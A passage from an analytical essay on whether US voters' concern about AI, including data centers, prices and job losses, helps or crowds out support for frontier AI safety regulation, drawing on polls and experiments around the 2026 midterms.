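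- **People use surveys to express opinions.** Some respondents used the comment box to complain that the questions favored the AI industry, and one called AI "the ruination of the entire world". Someone who feels that way will want to mark down a pro-AI candidate whether or not it would change their vote.

Politico's October poll has the same weaknesses, and party affected the answers. It found that 47% of people would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, but only 36% would be more likely to support a Republican who did. The position was the same, so the 11-point difference comes from what people think of the parties.

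Neither survey tested a candidate who campaigned on catastrophic risk. Toscano and Stone did ask about liability for such harms, and found that 70% of voters wanted AI companies held liable for giving instructions to a terrorist and 69% for a rogue system that shut down a power plant. About as many wanted liability when a chatbot persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide. A candidate who campaigned on catastrophic harms might therefore do as well as one who campaigned on child safety, but only if voters gave both issues the same weight when voting.

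### An illustration of what a position is worth

A simple calculation shows how preference and salience combine. Suppose two candidates take opposite sides on an AI safety rule. Some voters choose between them on that issue alone, and without it they would have split evenly. The candidate who supports the rule then gains:

change in margin = share of voters who decide on the issue × (share of them for the rule − share against)

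The natural values to try for the first term are 1% and 4%, the shares of Echelon's respondents who named AI as the biggest issue and as one of the top two. For the second term, the AI Policy Institute's poll found 78% in favor of mandatory standards and 8% in favor of no regulation, a gap of 70 points. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment suggests a split closer to 60% against 40%, a gap of 20 points.

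| Voters who decide on AI | 78% for, 8% against | 60% for, 40% against |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 4% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The gain would double if all of these voters switched from one candidate to the other, and it would be zero if they all already supported the candidate who shares their view. The 4% row is generous, because three-quarters of those people put another issue first.

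Even the highest figure, 2.8 points, is well short of Brown's five-point win in Ohio. The lowest would change the result only in a race decided by a fifth of a point or less. With so little to gain from supporting AI safety rules, a campaign manager would spend the advertising budget on ads about prices.

The same calculation explains why analysts disagree about data centers. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of respondents opposed a local data center. Assuming everyone else was in favor, the gap was 52 points. If 3% of voters decided on data centers, as in the TrueDot survey, the issue was worth about 1.6 points. If the 23% who told NBC that AI and data centers were crucial had decided on that alone, it would have been worth 12. Nearly one voter in ten would have had to choose on data centers alone to account for Brown's whole margin. That is possible in Ohio, where data centers were a bigger issue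 than in most states, but it is three times the national share in the TrueDot survey.

### How salience has moved

Concern about AI has risen much faster than its importance to voters. According to Politico, the share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to half in October. Over the same period, supporting data centers went from slightly helping a candidate to hurting them. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

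The share of voters who name AI as the biggest issue could hardly have risen as much. If it was 1% in June 2026, it can't have grown by more than about a point since 2024. Five months later, after a long campaign, Cygnal also put AI at 1%, although it asked a different question. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, and on the eve of the midterms it led jobs and the economy by 19 points, according to Lundry.

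Salience can change quickly, though. In Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025), 21% of likely voters named immigration as one of the two biggest issues. By June 2026, 14% did. The June list had one more option, which may explain a little of the drop, but the seven-point drop was still larger than AI's entire share. An issue's salience can presumably rise just as quickly.

### Latent opinion

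Many politicians pay attention to AI despite its low salience today because they are also thinking about the next campaign. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians worry a great deal about latent opinion, meaning what voters would think and do if someone gave them a reason. In the calculation above, a cautious incumbent would replace today's 1% with the share of voters a skilled opponent could persuade to care.

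Politicians' behavior on data centers looks like a response to this. In the spring, few senior congressional staff in the Punchbowl News survey expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top issues. By August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee was warning the industry that data centers could make Husted lose his race. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause in construction the same month. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, approved a one-year halt to new projects. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen the governors' polling.

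These politicians acted on an issue that hardly any voters ranked first. They may have had better local information than national polls provide, or they may have feared how a rival could use the issue.

An incumbent can adopt the popular position on an issue before a rival exploits it, which removes the difference between the candidates and the issue's effect on votes. A poll can therefore find that AI has no effect on votes in a race where electoral pressure has already changed AI policy. Frontier regulation could also spread without becoming a major voting issue, because large majorities in both parties prefer binding standards to no regulation.

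Catastrophic risk is harder for a political rival to exploit than data centers are, because voters can identify a data center and its owner and connect it to their monthly power bill, while a weak safety law has no visible consequences until something goes wrong. Politicians can also defuse an issue with modest measures. Husted backed a bill that would have asked states to consider whether to stop data centers from raising power bills, a much smaller step than the pause Rogers wanted. Since few voters know the details of AI laws, a legislator who worries about latent opinion on AI might feel just as safe after passing a mild disclosure rule or a children's chatbot law as after passing strict frontier regulation.

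## The arguments for crowding out and for reinforcement

Voters who care most about prices and jobs could leave frontier regulation with less support than it would otherwise have, or with more. People who expect crowding out think that everyday concerns use up something that laws against catastrophic risk need. They don't always mean the same thing by this, because at least four things could run short:

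- worry, if people anxious about losing their jobs become less anxious about an engineered pandemic
- votes, if people stay anxious about both but choose a candidate on jobs alone
- legislative time, if hearings, staff hours and floor votes go to electricity bills
- the content of a bill, if Congress passes an AI law about children and chatbots, and the part on catastrophic risk drops out or gets traded away

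Each kind of crowding out can happen without the others. The public could be as frightened of a catastrophe as ever while Congress spends the year on power bills. Negotiators with plenty of time could still cut a safety clause to win over a reluctant senator.

Rising prices crowd out frontier AI regulation only if voters would give regulation more attention once prices stopped rising. AI's low salience does not show this by itself, because people who now vote on the cost of living might then turn to healthcare or immigration rather than AI.

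### The crowding-out argument

The argument for crowding out starts from the fact that people can follow only so many problems, so concerns about rent and wages leave little attention for a disaster that hasn't happened. Even voters who notice the danger reward politicians for helping after a disaster rather than for preventing one. Regulation also has visible costs, while its benefit is a disaster avoided, which people don't see. Voters want something done about AI, but a legislature can satisfy them by passing a popular law on another AI problem and doing nothing more.

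*A crisis of one's own* (2024), from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, draws on a contrast that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made about climate policy, between people who worry about the end of the month and people who worry about the end of the world. It argues that one crisis usually dominates for each social group. If that is right, crises compete partly through groups of voters rather than within each voter's mind, and whichever group is larger sets the agenda.

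### Worry holds up better than attention

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much, so as one threat grows, concern about others should shrink. Most tests of this idea involve climate change, which resembles catastrophic AI risk in being large, uncertain and mostly in the future.

COVID-19 gave researchers a good opportunity to test whether worry about one problem crowds out worry about another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was. Three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word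 "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as worry about COVID-19 grew in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

War seems to work similarly. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares surveys of 27 European countries from just before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the following autumn. Climate worry rose in 19 countries and fell in none, though an exceptionally hot summer in between probably explains some of the rise. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine, about half of whom said the war had changed their lives completely. Even there, nearly half were highly worried about climate-related weather.

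The hypothesis has more support from recessions than from the pandemic. Błaszczyk and Dyczek's review includes British and American studies in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during an economic downturn. These studies matter more here than the pandemic results because the cost of living is the concern most likely to displace AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a permanent worry for more people. Catastrophic AI risk is a much newer worry, so the older recession studies may be the closer comparison.

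Support for a costly policy is also more fragile than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large European survey experiment from 2022 in which some respondents read a reminder about climate change before giving their view on fuel taxes. About 28% supported the taxes without the reminder and 40% with it. When the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression, support was only about 30%. When respondents were told that the damage was distant and uncertain, support fell only to 37%. It seems that respondents could think ahead but that mentioning a second crisis was enough to distract them.

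A bad economy probably won't persuade people that AI is safe, but it could make them less willing to pay for rules.

### Do stories of extinction distract from everyday harms?

The best-known experiments on AI and distraction test whether the opposite happens, with talk of extinction drawing concern away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some critics of the AI safety movement say it does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

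Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. Participants each read five headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated outcomes on, among other things, how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

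Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In one study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result that the next, larger study didn't reproduce. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

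This is good evidence that headlines about existential risk do not distract people from immediate harms, but only over a few minutes. It does not show that worry about jobs leaves concern about catastrophe intact, because a strong concern might easily displace a weak one even if the reverse does not happen. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group read about immediate harms, so the same design could test the reverse effect, but their published regressions cover only the existential headlines. The experiments measured beliefs, not votes or the use of legislative time.

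### Do voters reward prevention?

The main evidence that they don't comes from American disaster policy. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which pays for damage after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their model was roughly:

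incumbent party's vote share = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Relief and preparedness are measured as the logarithm of spending per person (plus one dollar) over the three years before the election. The county effect controls for whatever is constant about a place, such as its politics or its exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect controls for national conditions. The estimates therefore come from changes within counties.

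Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the incumbent party's vote share, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The top of its 95% confidence interval was about 0.07, compared with an estimate of 0.45 for relief, so the data rule out a reward for preparedness close to the one for relief.

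Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians spend money where it wins votes.

Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so delayed benefits don't explain why voters ignored preparedness. Their response depended on who got the money. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as grants for clearing debris. This makes the result more discouraging for frontier regulation, which provides a collective benefit and pays nothing directly to individuals.

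Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that voters may care about prevention even when elections don't reward it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Increasing spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief, even though respondents learned that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for it.

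Like Toscano and Stone's candidates, these governors were hypothetical, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022 (82%), compared with 75% of legislative referendums generally. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average, so this shows only that prevention is about as popular as other measures. Even that is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters don't value prevention.

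The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation and cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes that will not advertise a prevention record, so voters won't learn of it.

For AI, this makes the premise a claim about how politicians campaign rather than about voters. Publicity could earn a politician credit for frontier regulation, but that credit would be harder to earn than credit for flood protection. Floods happen every year, so a governor can point to a town that stayed dry, while no one can identify a pandemic that an audit prevented.

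### Visible costs and popular substitutes

The claim that regulation has visible costs fits a fuel tax much better than it fits the frontier AI laws now in force, which apply to a few rich companies and don't charge voters directly. Even in climate policy, where households often do pay, *Debunking the Backlash* (Abou-Chadi, Janssen and colleagues, 2024) found that most voters in three European countries did not expect regulation to cost them their jobs and wanted more ambitious policy. Gilens and colleagues accept that opposition to climate measures can be strong when people notice the personal cost. The claim therefore becomes more accurate as the rules become stricter.

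Lawmakers might also treat a popular AI law as enough. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found a similar effect among survey respondents in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. When a carbon tax was the only option, 70% supported it, but far fewer did when they could choose a green energy "nudge", which steers people toward cleaner power without forcing them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the effect vanished once respondents learned how little the nudge would achieve. Raimi (2022) judges that crowding out between climate policies is often small and not inevitable.

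Unlike survey respondents, legislators have advisers who can tell them how little a mild law does, though legislators may prefer not to publicize it. Still, California did not stop regulating after one AI law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom was acting on another wave of technology bills a year after signing SB 53. But SB 53, the frontier law, came first, so this case is only a partial test of crowding out.

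Two AI safety bills in Congress failed because of opposition, although legislative time also appeared short. By mid-September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as essentially shut. The debate over slowing frontier AI dominated US technology policy that month, and when senators tried to save time by fast-tracking the two bills, Republican senators blocked them, Lau and colleagues report. The bills might have failed even in a year when prices drew less attention.

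I would worry most about the content of bills. A shortage of legislative time delays frontier regulation, but pre-emption like that in the Trahan and Obernolte draft, which Roll Call covered, could remove some existing regulation. Popular provisions on children or jobs would make such a bill easier to vote for.

### The reinforcement argument

The opposing argument also has four premises. People worry about the same few companies for different reasons, so distrust over one harm carries over to others. Some legal tools reduce several harms at once. Each new grievance brings new allies. Passing any AI law gives a government the staff, powers and experience that make the next one easier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, argues more generally that people should assume concern about one AI harm does not distract from another unless someone shows otherwise.

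There is some evidence for shared distrust. The climate studies found that worries often rise together, and in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. Toscano and Stone's liability questions drew similar support for catastrophic harms and for harm to a teenager, which is also consistent with shared distrust. But politicians can infer from this distrust only whom voters are angry with, not what law they want. Voters may also distrust the government that would enforce the law.

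Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized people for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaigner could use this to build support for regulation in general. But the people mobilized this way would not necessarily back a rule on bioweapons, and a campaign that wins a law on chatbot companions may then disband.

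Some legal tools can address more than one AI risk. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Depending on what the guardrails cover, such an order could protect teenagers and also make it harder to misuse a model for weapons. Liability, outside audits, whistleblower protection and incident reporting could also serve both purposes, but an age limit or a discount on electricity bills could not. Even the tools that could serve both need the right scope. SB 53's reporting rules do little about harm to children, and a children's law could easily fail to cover bioweapons.

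Coalitions have widened. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes bills from Kennedy and Josh Hawley, both Republicans, and from Sanders, who wants superintelligence banned. Senators told reporters that none of the bills was moving. The three agree that AI companies need restraining, but each has proposed a different restraint. Allies also want something in return. The Senate draft that Stan reported offered new federal safety powers in exchange for the loss of state laws, a trade that a safety advocate could reasonably accept or refuse.

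The evidence that one law makes another easier to pass comes from climate policy. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found that other climate policies consistently came before carbon pricing. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* uses California and Germany to explain how early, second-best policies might build coalitions and lower costs until stricter ones become possible. It also warns that a bad early policy can become locked in.

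A consistent order of climate laws doesn't prove that the early ones caused the later ones, because governments that care about the climate would pass easy laws before hard ones anyway. The inference is also weaker for AI, because a subsidy for solar panels and a carbon price serve the same goal, while a children's chatbot law and a bioweapons rule do not. The most plausible link is that lawyers who have sued an AI company over harm to children know how to get its internal safety records, and could use that skill in a case about frontier AI.

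### A halt that causes a recession

The two concerns could coexist when the policy is a safety audit, which doesn't raise anyone's rent. They could conflict if only a full halt to AI development would prevent a catastrophe and the halt would cause a recession.

An incumbent who cares only about re-election would compare two losses. Retrospective voting, the habit of punishing governments for recent conditions, makes the recession costly for certain. A catastrophe would cost more, but it might not happen before the election. The incumbent halts AI only if:

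chance of catastrophe before the election × votes lost to a catastrophe > votes lost to a recession

Suppose a recession would reduce an incumbent's vote share by 5 points and a catastrophe would reduce it by 20. Accepting the recession to prevent the catastrophe then gains votes only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 25%. These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, yet the incumbent has no electoral reason to prevent it. A politician can lose office only once, so the electoral penalty stops growing at some point even as the death toll rises.

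After a successful halt, voters would see a recession and no catastrophe, just as they would if the danger had never been real. The incumbent could try to explain, and Gilens and colleagues' results suggest that some voters would listen. If an explanation won back 3 of the 5 points, the threshold would fall to 10%. But Gilens and colleagues' respondents accepted higher taxes and program cuts, which are much milder than mass unemployment. When Quinnipiac asked about the pace of AI, 30% chose a halt, but the question did not mention a recession.

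Reinforcement would mostly fail under a long halt to AI development. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might welcome the halt at first, but many of them would then lose their jobs to the recession it caused. So a good deal of the disagreement between the two arguments depends on how strict frontier regulation needs to be. Someone who thinks audits, testing and a power to block a few dangerous models would be enough can reasonably hope that everyday concerns such as job loss will help, while someone who thinks only a long halt would work should expect those concerns to get in the way.

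### What each argument predicts

| Evidence | Crowding out | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Concern about catastrophe falls as concern about jobs or bills rises | Both rise, often in the same people |
| Votes | Candidates who win on prices or data centers ignore frontier regulation | Those candidates go on to support it |
| Legislative time | Legislatures that take up everyday AI problems reach frontier bills later or never | They reach them sooner |
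| Content of bills | Popular AI bills omit catastrophic risk or override state frontier laws | Popular bills carry frontier rules that could not pass alone |
| An economic downturn | Governments weaken or delay frontier rules | Governments keep them, because anger at the companies persists |

Counting laws won't show which argument is right, because a legislature that favors regulating technology may pass both kinds of law without either helping the other. Better evidence for reinforcement would be a sponsor who came to frontier regulation through another AI issue, or a safety clause that passed because it was attached to a popular bill. A frontier bill's failure counts as crowding out only if the votes, the time or the space in the bill went to something else. If it fails because companies lobbied against it or a governor vetoed it, everyday concerns may have had nothing to do with it.

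## Jobs

Fear of losing work to AI increases voters' support for government intervention, but mostly for intervention that protects jobs. Frontier AI regulation does not help workers whose employers are replacing them with software. Some policies that worried workers support would also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, unions and AI safety groups both want to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws.

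### How many jobs AI has cost so far

US employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026 and for 142,393 from January to November, about a fifth of the total for those months. The figures come from a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The firm has counted 214,218 such cuts since 2023, two-thirds of them in 2026. Insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, now cite AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

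The numbers are still small, at fewer than one in a thousand US jobs. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. Blumenfeld (2026) reports for Challenger that employers announced 41% fewer job cuts overall than in the same months of 2025.

The figures are also uncertain because announced cuts are only plans. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, for example, runs to 2030. Companies may also prefer to credit AI for cuts rather than admit to weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labor data did not support employers' claims. According to CFi.CN, researchers have not found mass unemployment from AI, although early-career workers have suffered more than others.

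November's count was more than 16 times October's, and Challenger published it a month after the midterms. When they voted, people had heard many warnings but seen few job losses, so the 2026 results are a poor guide to how an electorate would react to mass layoffs.

### An invented politician talks about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a politician could rally people by talking about AI and jobs. The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most respondents (66%) already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

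The researchers gave a control group nothing to read and randomly gave everyone else one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician:

- an optimistic speech, which predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI
- a pessimistic speech, which predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons" and promised to protect workers
- a balanced speech, which called the future uncertain and promised to do both

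Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, wrote two arguments for or against intervention, and chose policies from a list of nine. Finally, they could sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the speeches, on the public website Change.org.

| Change compared with no speech | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
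|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

Without a speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign something. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention to about 71% but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits only the optimistic and balanced speeches.

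Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website, and more than half of those chose the balanced petition. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the speeches, so the effects in the table concern only what people said they would do.

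The pessimistic speech did mobilize people over 65, a large group that votes at high rates. It raised their willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. That is about four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the researchers looked at more than a dozen groups. Most people that age have retired and can't lose a job to AI, so they were presumably thinking of their children or the country.

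None of this was demand for regulation of frontier AI. The closest policy on the list was "stronger regulations on AI and social media", which the survey defined as protecting privacy and limiting data collection, face recognition and the spread of information without consent. Support for regulating or breaking up technology companies rose slightly after every speech, including the optimistic one.

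The written arguments are more useful here because respondents could mention any danger. The pessimistic speech made them much more likely to mention jobs, but in the full sample it did not change how often they made other arguments against AI, a mixed category that appears to include security and existential threats. In Italy, arguments about jobs rose by 17.3 points and the others fell by 5.2. That looks like crowding out, but each person had room for only two arguments, so an extra one about jobs left less room for others.

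The effects also faded within about two months. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again, the speeches had no measurable effect on policy preferences.

### Why parties held back

The two main parties in each of the three countries had barely mentioned AI in their platforms, and their leaders seldom posted about it on Facebook. Battiston and colleagues think this was a sensible strategy. Populists look for issues that divide people, but respondents in all three countries moved toward the balanced petition. Mainstream parties usually offer redistribution or regulation, and a gloomy speech raised support for those policies no more than a cheerful one did. Nobody knew who the long-term losers would be, so a party that took a strong position could easily have defended the wrong group. The researchers worry that voters who want action and see none will lose faith in politicians.

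By 2026 parties were no longer so quiet, at least in the United States. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticized the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research in March for testing which messages about AI and affordability would win Democrats votes. In April the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, said organized labor would make limits on AI a key midterm issue, according to Ryan's *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (2026).

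Candidates mostly campaigned on data centers and offered much less on jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI would then take over. Mills reports that when asked what policymakers could do for them, Mamo conceded that there was no robust set of answers yet.

Members of parliament show the same hesitation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find the 5,317 that linked AI or automation to work, about one in 285. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved promoting or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensating workers. Even the regulation category mostly covers workplace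 matters, such as limits on surveillance and a say for workers over how employers use AI.

The 2026 campaigns made only part of this explanation out of date. American politicians turned unease about AI into votes on ballot measures, which a general petition about "technological change" could not have shown was possible. They did so by focusing on data centers, which voters could refuse to have nearby. No one has found a comparable target for anger about jobs, and it is still uncertain who will lose work and what would help them.

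### What threatened workers ask for

Some experiments suggest that people who feel threatened by technology want it slowed down more than they want compensation. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos raised support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that in an experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022), information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. In a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, people who saw AI as a threat tended to prefer delaying job losses to helping workers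 adapt.

Other experiments found almost no change in people's policy preferences. Menon and Zhang had some of their 2,440 US respondents read that human-level AI might be only a few years away. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that these readers thought automation might arrive a little sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Anelli and colleagues may have got a response where Menon and Zhang did not because a video of a machine doing your own work is probably more alarming than a paragraph about progress in general.

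Using AI can reduce support for restricting it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, all with ChatGPT accounts, and gave them three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group were no more afraid for their jobs than the others. They were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to support government limits on it, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers think these people expected to gain from AI and worried about those who wouldn't.

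Less than half an hour with a useful chatbot lowered people's support for frontier regulation, so everyday experience of AI may not build that support. But the chatbot was the 2023 version, and someone who tried a 2026 model, which can finish a day's work unaided, might well come away more worried.

Workers who want AI slowed could mean slower adoption, where employers replace fewer people with existing models, or slower development, where companies take longer to build more capable ones. Only slower development would do much to reduce catastrophic risk. If a law stopped insurers from replacing claims staff with a model, someone could still use that model to design a pathogen. A safety rule that delayed a dangerous new model, however, would not stop insurers from replacing claims staff with current ones. The experiments did not ask workers which kind of slowing they wanted.

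### How automation has moved votes

Chueri and Törnberg cite several studies finding that workers exposed to earlier automation, such as industrial robots, have been more likely to support radical-right parties. One explanation in this research is that workers blamed immigration and foreign trade for losses that machines had caused. If people who lose jobs to AI react the same way, more of them will vote for border controls and tariffs, with no particular demand for AI rules.

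Radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in about 80% to 86% of their speeches that took a clear view on AI and work, in line with other right-wing parties. Only the radical left consistently treated AI as a threat to be restricted. A worker who votes for the radical right after losing a job to AI would therefore usually be supporting a party that wants AI adopted faster.

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found a different pattern in the United States, where AI seems to have helped Democrats. They compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and looked at hiring rather than layoffs, measured by the number of AI job vacancies per unemployed person in each county. Local conditions can affect both hiring and votes. To isolate the part of the increase in AI hiring that came from outside the county, they combined each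 county's mix of occupations with the nationwide surge in AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. The researchers attribute the gain to moderate voters rewarding the party in the White House for a better local economy, and to AI jobs attracting graduates, who lean Democratic.

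The effect looks too large, because the increase in hiring was only about 0.1% of vacancies, and so few jobs could hardly have changed one vote in thirty. The researchers controlled for robots, import competition and COVID-19, but places that attract AI employers differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences probably still affect the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, neither reason for the effect has anything to do with voters' opinions on AI rules. Moderates who reward the president's party for a boom would presumably punish it for AI layoffs, whatever its record on AI safety.

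Promising to protect workers may not win many votes. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Borwein and others in which candidates who promised protection gained less support from technological change than from offshoring. The issue could still become partisan. *The Politics of AI* reports that education and occupation explain why Democrats use AI more than Republicans do, but not why the parties' supporters differ over the risk of losing their jobs to it. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the study by Borwein and colleagues also suggests that beliefs about who will win and lose from AI follow existing party lines, and that politicians could easily exploit this. If voters came to see all AI regulation as one party's jobs policy, frontier regulation could lose its current support in both parties.

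### Which job proposals would also reduce catastrophic risk

Unions set much of the 2026 agenda on AI and work. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, and promised to press both parties in 2026 and 2028. With little federal oversight of AI at work, unions have also been negotiating safeguards directly with employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

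The most ambitious proposals in Congress are an AI tax, from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Casar, and a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data-center construction until there are national safeguards for workers, consumers, privacy and the environment. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% of US workers in a June poll supported an unemployment fund paid for by taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, and that this was the least popular idea in the poll.

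The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* distinguishes rules for developing AI safely, such as testing models before deployment, from social policies that distribute the gains. Most job proposals are social policies.

| Proposal | Would it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| Retraining | No. It changes what workers can do, not what models can do. |
| Basic income or an unemployment fund | Not directly. |
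| Tax on companies that replace workers with AI | Slightly, if lower demand means less money for new models. |
| Limits on AI-related layoffs, or a union say over workplace AI | Hardly. These rules bind employers, not developers. |
| Product liability for AI companies | Partly. It gives developers a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for a pandemic. |
| Halt to new data centers | Possibly, by slowing the training of larger models, but companies could build abroad. |
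| Keeping state AI laws in force | Yes, where a state has a frontier law. |
| Federal testing of models before deployment | Yes, if the tests cover weapons and loss of control. |

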